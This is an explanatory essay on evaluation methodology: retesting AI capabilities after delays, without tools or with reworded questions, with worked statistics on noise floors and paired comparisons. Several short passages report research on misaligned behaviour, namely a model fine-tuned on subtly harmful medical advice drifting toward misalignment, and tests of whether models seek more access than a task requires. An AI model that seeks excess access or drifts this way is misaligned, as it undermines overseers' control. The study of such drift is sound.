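# Testing whether AI capabilities hold up: temporal delay, scaffold removal and distribution shift

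## The three families of test and the question they answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish benchmark results to show what their systems can do, but most of these results are snapshot scores, which record one sitting under one set of conditions. A capability is what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, and a single score is only evidence for it. One way to get better evidence is to change the conditions deliberately and test again. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) sorted such changes, which he calls perturbations, into three families. In temporal delay, the evaluator asks again later, in a fresh session. In scaffold removal, the evaluator takes away documents, tools and other aids. In distribution shift, the evaluator changes the questions so that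 they differ from those in training or in the first test. The evaluator compares each changed condition with the unaltered one, called the baseline.

Suppose a system is told that a pump moves 1,846 litres of water in 13 minutes and is asked how many litres it moves in 31 minutes at the same rate. The pump moves 142 litres a minute, so the system is right when it answers 4,402. The evaluator now knows that it got this question right, in this wording, with whatever aids it had, on that day. This leaves open whether the system would do as well next week, without a calculator, or if the same sum appeared in a different story.

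Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this gap to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far is green. A thing is "grue" if it was examined before a certain date and is green, or if it was not and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is therefore both green and grue, and the two descriptions differ only for emeralds that nobody has examined yet. Benchmarks have the same problem. "Can reason about proportions" and "can do rate problems in the usual textbook wording" both fit the system that answered 4,402. A thousand more rate problems in the usual wording won't distinguish between them, but a perturbation might, because it can produce a case where the two descriptions differ.

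### What a system draws on when it answers

Most of the systems under test are built around a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it does with a given input. Any skill the model has at division is stored in these weights. A model whose weights stay the same in use is called a frozen model, and Khoja and Hiscott (2025) point out in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that such a model therefore learns nothing lasting from the people who use it.

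The model can still use the text in its context window, which is all the text it can take into account at one time. This includes the user's question, the conversation so far, any instructions from the developer and any pasted documents. Large windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a user mentions the pump's rate early in a conversation, the model can use it twenty messages later because the earlier message is still in the window. In a clean session, which is a new conversation with no earlier text, notes or memory carried over, the model no longer has the rate. Khoja and Hiscott call this a kind of "amnesia".

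A provider may also keep a prompt cache, which stores intermediate computation for text the model has already processed. If a thousand requests open with the same long manual, the provider can process the manual once, which saves time and money. The cache holds nothing that wasn't in the text, and a request that leaves the manual out doesn't benefit from it, so it isn't a memory, though people sometimes mistake it for one.

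A scaffold is everything around the model that helps it: supplied context, retrieval, tools, memory files that carry notes from one session to the next, and agent software that lets the model work through a task in many steps. Retrieval fetches documents from an outside store and adds them to the context, an arrangement usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Tools are programs the model can call, such as a calculator or a web search. Someone who types the pump problem into a commercial assistant often can't see how much of the scaffold contributed to the answer. The model may have multiplied 142 by 31 unaided or used a calculator.

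### A score for general intelligence, and a complaint about it

Reynolds was responding to *A Definition of AGI*, in which Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and proficiency of its thinking. They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists drew from a century of statistical work on human test results, and weighted ten domains equally. They then scored OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

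| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored thirty points more than GPT-4, but none of the gain came from long-term memory. Both models scored zero on storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. The sample questions are about everyday things, such as the name of a person the user met yesterday or the main conflict in a film from last weekend.

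Users may not notice the zero for long-term storage, because practitioners work around it. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for strengths in one area that cover for a serious weakness in another. For example, a programmer may make up for the lack of long-term storage by loading a whole codebase into a long context window at the start of each session. They object that this is expensive and breaks down on tasks that accumulate context over days or weeks. Similarly, a model that can't reliably recall what is in its weights, and often invents an answer instead, looks much better with a search engine attached. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that their total score can mislead, since a system could score 90% with nothing for storage and be badly impaired in practice. They therefore ask evaluators to publish the score for each domain along with the total. They also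 advise rewording the questions, because companies sometimes train on material close to the test.

Reynolds accepts the ten domains but objects to weighting them equally and to testing in a single sitting. He argues that the weights should differ because a slow system can still learn over time, while a fast one that retains nothing cannot build on experience. On the second point, suppose a model scores 70% on reasoning, then 30% on similar problems in a new session 24 hours later. Current practice reports the 70%, and in his view evaluators can't distinguish a durable ability from a brittle performance by giving a test once. This is slightly unfair to Hendrycks and colleagues, whose storage tasks do return to material after a delay. But that delay is part of the task, and their scheme doesn't require repeating the reasoning or mathematics tests a week later.

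The complaint rests on a view of what intelligence is. Some philosophers of science describe certain kinds of thing as homeostatic property clusters, which are sets of properties that tend to occur together because causal mechanisms link them. The boundaries of a cluster are fuzzy, and its members can vary. Biological species are the standard example, since their members resemble one another because they interbreed, share ancestors and have adapted to the same niche. Reynolds thinks human intelligence is a cluster of this sort. People who reason well also tend to have good working memories, and when one ability falters others partly compensate, as when a person under stress falls back on what they already know. If that is right, a list of abilities is an incomplete description of intelligence because it leaves out whatever holds them together, which an evaluator can examine only by disturbing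 the abilities. The tests are useful even to someone who doubts this account. A hospital that buys a system for dosage arithmetic, for example, needs to know whether it still calculates correctly when a question is reworded.

### The families in detail

For temporal delay, Reynolds specifies a baseline test and retests after 24 hours, 72 hours and 7 days, each in a clean session. For scaffold removal, the evaluator cuts the context window to 10% of its maximum length, switches retrieval off, and swaps tools for weaker ones. Distribution shift covers new vocabulary or syntax, tasks that apply a skill in another domain (his example is mathematical reasoning applied to literary analysis), and corruptions such as noise or missing information. The evaluator draws a random selection from each family on every run and publishes the random seeds only afterwards, to stop developers from training for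 the exact test. Reynolds also adds stability indices that summarize the results.

The pump problem can go through all of this.

| Condition | What the system gets | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The pump problem, with a calculator available | 4,402 litres |
| Temporal delay | The same problem in a clean session a week later | 4,402 litres |
| Scaffold removal | The same problem, no calculator | 4,402 litres |
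| Rewording | "Running steadily, a pump shifts 1,846 litres every 13 minutes. What volume has it shifted after 31?" | 4,402 litres |
| Another domain | A novel whose narrator claims that a ship made 1,846 miles in 13 days and, at the same pace, 4,800 in 31. Is the narrator reliable about this? | No: the same pace gives 4,402 miles |
| Noise | The original with typing errors in the words and the figures intact | 4,402 litres |
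| Missing information | The original without "in 13 minutes" | No answer is possible until someone supplies the time |

The last row is the only one where the baseline answer is no longer correct. A system that still produces 4,402 there can't have worked it out from the question, because a necessary figure is missing. It has probably seen the problem before or guessed the figure, and either way its earlier success looks less impressive.

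The novel requires more than the other rows do. The system has to notice that a sentence of fiction contains a checkable sum, do the sum unprompted, and then draw a conclusion about a character. It might fail at any of these steps, only one of which is arithmetic. Khoja and Hiscott report a real case of this kind. An engineer enlarged the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual logic problems, without changing their logic. The models then performed much worse. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that the models reasoned soundly but had trouble seeing the larger grids. This is plausible, but the drop in score would look the same if the reasoning had failed.

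Some of the perturbations barely affect the pump problem. It is about twenty words long, so it still fits easily in a context window cut to a tenth of its length, and no document in a retrieval store would help with it. These changes matter for questions that depend on information supplied earlier or retrieved from an outside source. If an evaluator tested them on self-contained arithmetic and found no drop in performance, the result would show very little about how much the system depends on its scaffold.

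Delay is the most puzzling case because a frozen model has nothing to forget. Its weights don't change, and the pump problem contains all the information it needs. Yet one of Reynolds's examples is a model that solves reasoning problems by matching them to patterns in its training data, then collapses after 72 hours because it retained nothing. That explanation can't be right for a frozen model, since the patterns are still in its weights. If the score did fall, the evaluator should look for another cause, such as a change the provider made to the product during the delay, or chance, since the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. A delay test is useful when someone has taught the system something new, because the system could lose what it learned.

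### Contortion and compensation

Hendrycks and colleagues treat any reliance on retrieval as a contortion. Reynolds calls a scaffold a contortion only if it replaces a missing ability. If it extends an ability the system already has, he calls it a compensation. His model of compensation is a person with a notebook or calculator, who works more slowly without it but can still work.

To distinguish compensation from contortion, Reynolds proposes testing systems with full scaffolds, degraded scaffolds and none. He imagines two systems that both score 80% on retrieval. The first keeps its facts in a 200,000-token context window, and its score falls to 45% when the window shrinks and 20% when the context is removed. The second uses RAG, and scores 70% when 30% of the database entries are corrupt and 65% when the database is switched off. The first system's scaffold is a contortion and the second's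 is a compensation. As a rule of thumb, Reynolds expects the score to fall by less than 20 percentage points at each step if the scaffold is compensatory. He treats a loss of more than 30 points at the first step, or near-total collapse at the second, as a sign of contortion. He doesn't say how to classify a system that falls between these thresholds, such as one that loses 25 points.

Suppose a system with a calculator solves nine in ten problems like the pump one. If it still solves eight without the calculator, the calculator compensates for occasional errors. If it solves none, it relied on the calculator for the arithmetic, though it may still have known which numbers to divide and multiply.

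Reynolds concludes from the distinction that evaluators should score systems with degraded or minimal scaffolds, and that a system that gets 90% with its aids and 45% without them has demonstrated a 45% capability. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend nearly the opposite in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind. They would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how their products work inside, the parts may be hard to separate, and a result for the bare model wouldn't represent what users get. They admit that this has awkward consequences. A model would become more intelligent whenever someone built better software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. And a test of memory for historical events wouldn't measure memory if the system could search the internet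 for the answers. At a minimum, they recommend giving people in the comparison group the same tools.

Much of this disagreement goes away once the evaluator says which object the claim is about. A model with a calculator and a model without one are different objects, each with its own capabilities. The score with the calculator matters to a firm that will always run it, while someone who wants to know whether the model can multiply needs the score without it. Reynolds himself moved toward this view in the 2026 paper, where a base model, the same model connected to a database, and a finished memo after a lawyer's review count as different objects, and evidence about one doesn't carry over to another without further support. On that view, neither the 90% nor the 45% is the real capability. Scaffold removal measures how much the 90% depends on the aids, which matters a good deal if the aids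 might fail.

### What anyone has measured

Reynolds's 2025 figures, including the fall from 70% to 30%, the two retrieval systems and the cut-offs at 20 and 30 points, are illustrations rather than measurements. He labels them as such or offers them as starting points for others to adjust, and he writes near the end that "the empirical work remains." He does accept that his account of how memory supports reasoning would be wrong if models that retain little of what they learn held up as well on new reasoning problems after 72 hours as models that retain a lot, given equal scores at the start.

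As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full set of tests. Reynolds's own later paper doesn't, and its main worked example, a legal research assistant, uses results he constructed for illustration. The measured evidence comes from researchers who each studied one kind of perturbation, usually without any interest in his scheme, using different models and scoring rules.

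In August 2026 the website for the Hendrycks framework still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a paper from November, still used the original table. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected GPT-5.4 with agent software around it to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every category. Khoja, who helped to write the framework, had put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on his essay with Hiscott, he said that the newest models had made him more confident of this. Neither Todd nor Khoja gave a new score. The 57% is therefore still the score of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, and its zero for storage is the figure most likely to mislead anyone who applies it to a current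 system with memory files.

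## Designing the test: the claim, the baseline and the controls

Suppose an evaluator gives a system 400 rate problems like the one about the pump. The system gets 320 right (80%) with a calculator and 296 right (74%) without one. Whether this six-point fall is real, and whether it matters, depends on decisions the evaluator should make before the test begins.

### The claim

One possible claim is about the most a system can do with every aid. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities need to test this claim because someone who wants to misuse a system will give it whatever tools help. The European Union's code of practice for AI therefore requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning ways of getting the best performance out of a model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Examples include scaffolding,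 tools and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. The 74% is irrelevant to this claim. The 80% shows that the system can do at least that well, and the evaluator's next step is to try a better calculator or more attempts.

A bank whose calculator service sometimes fails needs to know how well the system performs without it. For the bank, the relevant result is the 74% scored without the calculator, which adds six points when it is available.

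Someone who relies on each answer cares more about how evenly the system performs. Researchers at Princeton applied twelve reliability metrics to 14 models over more than 500 benchmark runs, then urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make reliability an evaluation objective alongside accuracy. Suppose that, without the calculator, the system failed 40 problems it had previously solved but solved 16 it had previously failed. Its results would differ on 56 of the 400 problems, or 14%, which measures unevenness better than the six-point drop in accuracy. A system that lost 40 problems and gained 40 would still score 80% but would be less even, because its results would differ on 80 problems.

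A claim about an aid should also specify the aid's state, since removing a calculator and supplying a faulty one are different tests. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, defines three success rates for the same task, based on whether the evaluator supplies no prerequisite information, correct information, or corrupted information. If the third rate is below the first, the corrupted information has misled the model.

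### The unit under test

The evaluator must also say whether the claim is about the weights alone or the model together with its scaffold. Anything that stays fixed in every condition is part of the system being tested. In the example, the calculator varies, so it is a condition. If web search was on throughout, the results are about a model with web search, even if the evaluator publishes them under the model's name.

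The word "agent" is too ambiguous to specify what is being tested. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) points out that people use it for systems that call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that adapt over time, and that these need different evaluations.

The description should also include the model's settings, such as whether step-by-step reasoning is on. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then looked for misaligned behaviour on unrelated questions. With reasoning on, the model's answers hardly changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share rose. An evaluator who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on,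 would have missed the decline at lower harmful shares.

### From answers to a capability

Even when the claim and the unit are fixed, inferring a capability from a set of answers depends on a theory, which evaluators rarely state. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, borrow several theories from educational testing. Classical test theory treats the average score as the true score plus random error. Item response theory estimates an underlying ability, accounting for each question's difficulty. Cognitive diagnostic models estimate mastery of separate skills, such as the addition and subtraction needed to solve 3 + 4 − 1. Bayesian network models add dependencies between the skills.

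Jo and Wilson applied all four to the answers of seven open models on eight tasks, each in several wordings. The first two theories mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one model was equally accurate on two tasks and got a lower ability estimate on one of them because its questions were easier. The network model gave markedly higher scores for social reasoning than the diagnostic model. The network model included an extra skill, world knowledge, that could account for some of the errors. The answers were the same in every case, so the differences came entirely from the theories.

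They model a score as capability plus a shift caused by the phrasing, and assume that the shifts average out to zero over all the natural ways of asking. On that assumption, the original wording has no special status as a baseline, and it usually comes from the same few people who wrote the rest of the benchmark. If a score falls from 80% to 74% when an evaluator rewords the questions, the original wording may have raised the score by chance, and the average over several wordings is a better estimate of capability than either figure. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because there is no list of all the natural phrasings.

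On a traditional philosophical analysis, a person can do something if they would do it were they to try. Adapted to models, the analysis is that a model can add if, under some conditions and across many different sums, it reliably gets the answer right whenever adding is the best explanation of its output. Adding is a good explanation if the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. A model instructed to answer 57 to everything gets 23 + 34 right only by coincidence, since it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

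An evaluator needs some changes that should alter the answer as well as some that shouldn't. For example, a pump that moves 142 litres a minute moves 4,402 litres in 31 minutes and 5,254 litres in 37. If the question is changed from 31 minutes to 37 and a system still answers 4,402, it wasn't calculating.

On this analysis, a model has a capability if it succeeds under one favourable set of conditions, even if it fails under others. That suits a claim about the most a system can do, but it is little use to the bank. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, on which a capability is present only if performance survives minor changes of wording. A model that fails when someone rephrases the question might have the capability on the first definition but lacks it on the second, so evaluators who don't say which definition they are using can keep disagreeing about the same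 result.

### The noise floor

Before altering anything, the evaluator should run the baseline at least twice. The variation between unaltered runs is the noise floor, and it can be large. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) ran an unmodified 7-billion-parameter model twice on 40 hard problems in mathematics and programming. The two runs had the same outcome, right or wrong, on only 31 of them. If the same proportion changed here, 90 of the 400 rate problems would have different outcomes in two identical runs. A stronger model on easier problems should vary less, but the evaluator has to measure the variation.

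The 56 changed results in the calculator test therefore mean little without a repeat run with the calculator for comparison. If the two runs with the calculator differ on 26 problems, removing it roughly doubled the number of changes. If they differ on 60, there is no sign that removing it made the system less consistent. It is best to do the repeat run in the same period as the run without the calculator, because a provider's product can vary from day to day.

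Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words. At temperature zero, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it used to get it right 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to get it right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this triples the part of the variance that comes from differences between questions, which repetition cannot reduce. Lowering the temperature also changes the unit under test. A better method is to ask each question several times and average the results. If the questions range evenly from impossible to certain, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half, but more repeats can never cut it by more than two thirds.

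The rest comes from the choice of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and distinguishes it from prediction noise, the variation in a model's answers to one fixed question. Running the same 400 problems ten times measures only prediction noise, not how the system would have done on another 400 equally good problems. This matters when the claim extends beyond those 400, as it usually does. According to Executive Gov, NIST calls performance on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy".

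### Checking the altered items

Removing a calculator leaves the questions alone. When the perturbation changes the questions themselves, the evaluator has to check three things about each one.

The first is whether the task is still the same. Suppose someone rewords the end of the pump problem as "How much has it moved after another 31 minutes?" The question could now mean the total after 44 minutes, which is 6,248 litres. A system that gives this answer will be marked wrong even though it read the question sensibly.

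The evaluator must also know the right answer to the changed question. Changing 1,846 litres to 1,850, for example, makes the answer about 4,411.5, so the marking rule has to allow for rounding. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against concluding from one failed item that a model lacks a capability, because the cause may be ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer.

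Finally, the altered version shouldn't be harder for people. Changing 1,846 to 1,850 fails this requirement too. 1,846 divides evenly by 13 and 1,850 doesn't, so a lower score on the new version could reflect the harder division.

Reviewers should do all this before they see any results, or they will be tempted to look for faults only in the items the system failed. Kaplan reviewed every question in the drift study before use, and one criterion was that no reasonable reviewer would dispute the right answer. But Kaplan was the only reviewer, and one person's judgment is a weak check on what others would dispute. Some researchers who reword benchmarks now reject any item that fails a fixed set of tests.

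Controls can then rule out particular explanations of a fall, or of the absence of one.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| The original items again, with nothing changed | Chance, or a change in the product or the marking |
| The original items sent through the software that makes the alterations, with the alteration switched off | A fault in the test software |
| People answer both versions | The altered items are simply harder |
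| Experts answer the altered items independently | A wrong or disputed answer key |
| A change already known to lower scores, such as a much weaker model | A test too insensitive to register a fall |

The software check is easy to skip. In the study of output quality, Kaplan included a speed-up technique that provably leaves the distribution of a model's outputs unchanged, so any measured loss had to come from the experiment itself. This check exposed two defects during development that would otherwise have looked like real losses. Kaplan also included two settings already known to reduce quality, and the test detected both, though the losses were about twice as large as predicted.

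If people's scores also drop by six points on the reworded problems, the system has shown no special weakness. Even if their scores don't drop, the rewording could still have changed the task in a way that people silently corrected for, as readers do with a misprint. Experts who write down both their answers and how they interpreted the question are more likely to reveal such a change.

### The arithmetic of 400 pairs

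The evaluator can compare results with and without the calculator on each of the 400 problems. A problem scores −1 if it was solved only with the calculator, +1 if it was solved only without it, and 0 if the result didn't change. With 40 problems at −1 and 16 at +1, the average is −24/400, or −0.06. The average of the squares is 56/400, or 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.1364. The standard error, which measures how far the result is likely to be from the true value, is √(0.1364/400), or about 1.85 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval for the fall in accuracy runs from 2.4 to 9.6 points.

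An evaluator who treated the two scores as independent samples would calculate a standard error of √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.74 × 0.26)/400), or about 2.97 points, and get an interval from 0.2 to 11.8. This interval barely excludes zero, and would have included it if the fall had been five points. The paired method is more precise because most of the problems are easy or hard for the system in both conditions. The system got 280 right both times and 64 wrong both times, and these cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. Averaging several answers per problem increases precision further. In Wang's example, a model scores about 50% on a benchmark of 164 programming problems, and the smallest significant difference falls from 11 points with independent samples to 8 with pairing, and to between 2 and 4 with pairing and averaging.

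Miller recommends working out beforehand how small an effect a test can detect. If about 14% of results change, 400 pairs give the evaluator an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of about five points. For a fall of three points, the evaluator would need about 1,200 pairs.

A small test can therefore easily fail to detect a difference. Suppose the measured fall had been one point, with the same standard error, giving a 90% interval from a gain of two points to a fall of four. That wouldn't be evidence that the calculator makes no difference. To support a claim of no difference, Kaplan chose in advance the smallest loss worth caring about and required the whole 90% interval to lie within that limit. An evaluator who had chosen a limit of three points would have to report this result as inconclusive.

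This assumes that the 400 problems are independent. If they instead come from 100 story templates, each with four sets of figures, and the system always succeeds or fails on all four together, there are effectively only 100 observations. The standard error doubles to about 3.7 points, and the interval runs from a gain of 1.2 points to a fall of 13.2. If the correlation within templates is 0.5, the standard error is about 2.9 points. Miller gives a real example, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

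The evaluator must cluster items when they share something that could make the system's results on them rise or fall together, such as a template, a passage or an original question that was reworded. Repeated answers to one question also need clustering unless the evaluator has averaged them first. Software such as *evalci* (2026) does this by resampling whole clusters. If every problem has its own story, the paired calculation is enough.

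### Registering the plan, and the lottery

An evaluator who tries ten perturbations and reports the worst will nearly always find a fall in score. The remedy is to register the plan publicly before the test, including the claim, the unit, the number of repeats, the rules for excluding items and the smallest fall of interest. Jo and Wilson offer an "Evaluation Card" that also records what a higher score should mean, and which sources of variation the evaluator averages over or holds fixed. Evaluators can still explore if they keep that work separate from the registered test. Kaplan chose two of seven kinds of behaviour because they had shifted most clearly in a preliminary run of the drift study. Since those results had guided the choice, Kaplan wrote new questions for both kinds and reported only the results from the new questions.

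Reynolds proposes a lottery that draws instances at random from each published family, to counter developers who train for the test. The lottery also restrains the evaluator, because once the random seeds (the numbers that determine the draw) are public, outsiders can repeat the draw and confirm that nobody picked the instances by hand.

The published protocol's registration step tells evaluators to include the randomization seeds for the items they will teach and retest, although the seeds are supposed to stay secret until the end. An evaluator could avoid this conflict by registering a cryptographic fingerprint of a long random seed, which fixes the draw without revealing it. Reynolds also argues that developers won't know which delay to prepare for, but his example includes one test at each of the three delays, so developers would know the delays in advance.

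The larger difficulty is that the family of items is still visible even though the lottery's draw is secret. Suppose the family consists of 50 rewordings of each of the 400 problems, or 20,000 items in total. That is very little by the standards of model training, so a developer who can reproduce the rewording method can train on all of them, and it then makes no difference which 400 the evaluator draws.

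Reynolds answers that training for robustness requires genuine capabilities. This has some force when the family is broad, because a model that can handle any natural rewording of a rate problem has the skill, however it got it. But a published family usually comes from a particular program or set of instructions, and a model can learn the resulting patterns of phrasing without getting better at wordings from elsewhere. Reynolds concedes later in the paper that his scheme doesn't eliminate gaming. The lottery does prevent hand-picking by the evaluator and training on a short list of known items.

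An evaluator can instead keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't check them for the faults described above. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. An evaluator can combine the two methods by publishing one family of rewordings and holding back another, written by different people. If a new model improves much more on the published family than on the other, its developer has probably trained for the test. Every system in the comparison should get the same draw, since differences between draws would add to the noise.

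## Temporal delay with a model that does not learn

Suppose an evaluator gives a frozen model the 400 rate problems twice, a week apart, each time in a clean session. The model processes the same input with the same weights, so retesting it after a week is equivalent to retesting it after a minute. If the scores differ by more than chance, the evaluator has learned something about the service, the questions or the world, but not about how well the model retains a skill.

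The prompt cache doesn't change this, because it holds only information that was already in the text. One of Reynolds's reasons for the delay is that the system can no longer rely on "cached activations", the intermediate values in such a cache. But according to *Prompt caching*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, the cache is used only when the text matches exactly, and it has no effect on the response. OpenAI describes its own cache similarly, and adds that the model still generates a new response each time, so identical requests can get different answers.

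The pump problem on its own is too short to cache, since the minimum is 512 tokens for Anthropic's newest models and 1,024 for OpenAI's. Anthropic keeps cached values for five minutes or an hour after their last use, depending on what the developer pays for, and OpenAI keeps them for 24 hours at most. A 72-hour delay therefore guarantees an empty cache, but this only means that the provider has to process the text again.

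### The fall from 70% to 30%

Reynolds gives the example of a model whose reasoning score fell from 70% in one session to 30% in another the next day. Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test was tiny. With 40 problems in each session, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so the fall is about four standard errors. The second set of problems may have been harder. If it wasn't, the most likely cause is that the first session had accumulated useful context, such as worked examples or corrections to earlier answers, and the evaluator removed it by closing the session. The score would then have fallen just as far in a new session a minute later. Reynolds suggests something similar when he mentions capabilities that depend on continuously feeding the model its own context, but he still presents the fall as a failure to persist overnight.

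Reynolds's prediction that models with poor retention will lose more reasoning ability after 72 hours has the same weakness. He argues that multi-step reasoning builds on retained intermediate results and learned strategies. But a frozen model works out the intermediate results of a new problem while solving it, and the strategies it learned in training are in its weights. If both sittings are clean sessions, a frozen model should therefore retain almost nothing it is taught but reason as well as before, which is the counterexample that Reynolds says would refute his account.

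The prediction could still come true if the first sitting included some teaching. A system that keeps notes would still have the lesson 72 hours later, but a frozen model in a clean session wouldn't. That result would show only that the lesson helped with the problems, not that reasoning in general depends on durable memory.

### Separating the session from the delay

The evaluator can vary the two independently to find out which matters. They first save a conversation containing whatever the original sitting had accumulated, say twenty worked examples. They then give the model the same problems either at the end of that conversation or in a clean session, and either immediately or after 72 hours. The table shows invented scores for three situations.

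| Condition | Only the context matters | The service also changed | A memory feature leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same session, no delay | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Same session, 72 hours | 69% | 58% | 70% |
| Clean session, no delay | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| Clean session, 72 hours | 30% | 19% | 63% |

When only the context matters, losing it lowers the score by 39 points with or without the delay, and the delay lowers it by one point, which is noise. When the service also changed, the score falls by 12 points over the 72 hours in both kinds of session. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see a 51-point fall and might blame all of it on the delay.

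A leak is harder to identify from the scores, because a model that hardly needs the worked examples would produce the same pattern. The evaluator can check by running the problems from an account that was never used for the conversation. If the model scores 31% there, the supposedly clean sessions had access to the examples.

Each problem needs its own copy of the saved conversation. Otherwise the context for later problems includes the answers to earlier ones, and the context for the 72-hour sitting includes the model's answers from the first sitting. Copies are easy to make through a provider's programming interface (API), because the software resends the whole earlier conversation with every turn, as Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code. The evaluator can store the text and resend it three days later. It is worth checking that the text is still complete,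 since some software replaces the early part of a long conversation with a shorter version, a process OpenAI calls compaction. If that happened during the delay, the two same-session conditions had different contexts.

### Random variation

A delayed retest does detect several things, most commonly chance variation. Setting the temperature to zero stops the model from choosing tokens at random, but the probabilities it assigns to them still fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that a provider processes requests from many users in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the results for each one. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

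These small differences can change the text. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent each prompt thirty times at temperature zero to GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI hosts, and to Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine. The hosted model gave about seven different answers per prompt, and the local one about three. Since these are different models, hosting may not explain the gap. Nicholson counted any change of wording as a new answer, so the figures don't show how often a right answer became wrong.

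Kaplan measured the noise floor of the October 2026 drift instrument, whose questions test dispositions such as whether a model seeks more access than its task requires. In what Kaplan calls a null test, 40 model configurations each answered every question twice. On the questions about self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

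Kaplan also calculated the smallest change that the instrument would detect four times out of five. On self-interest, it was about 3 points for a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. The same unmodified model's scores also differed by up to three points between server instances, even though Kaplan controlled the weights and the software. An evaluator who finds a two-point fall after 72 hours on a commercial service therefore can't attribute it to any particular cause.

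The evaluator can also introduce a difference by accident, as probably happened in a study of chatbots' political judgments. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to rate the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Each configuration rated them twice, back to back, every day for 30 days, always in a fresh temporary chat. Two answers from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, depending on the chatbot. Answers from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more, which looks like an effect of waiting overnight.

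But Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day and used the same order for both of that day's runs, so only the same-day runs had identical prompts. Vasilyev thinks the new order is the more likely cause, since one more day of news should hardly affect a judgment about something a president did years ago. The later figures fit this explanation, because the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points over the following 24 days for four of the five configurations. An extra run each day with the list reshuffled would have shown whether the order was the cause.

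### Silent changes by the provider

A provider can change the model, the instructions it adds to every conversation, or the software and hardware that run the model, without changing the name that users see. Accounts of this subject usually begin with Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who in 2023 compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% without any version change, but Chauvin and colleagues point out that the versions were explicitly different. The result shows that an update can make a model worse at a task, but it is not evidence of a silent change. The measure was also strict, since a model that began adding explanations around good code would fail it too.

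Chauvin and colleagues looked directly for silent changes at 189 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a particular model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and requested one token in reply, together with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. To allow for normal fluctuation, they averaged each token's log-probability over 24 hourly samples and compared it with the average over the next 24. They counted a change only if the average difference across tokens exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean for that endpoint.

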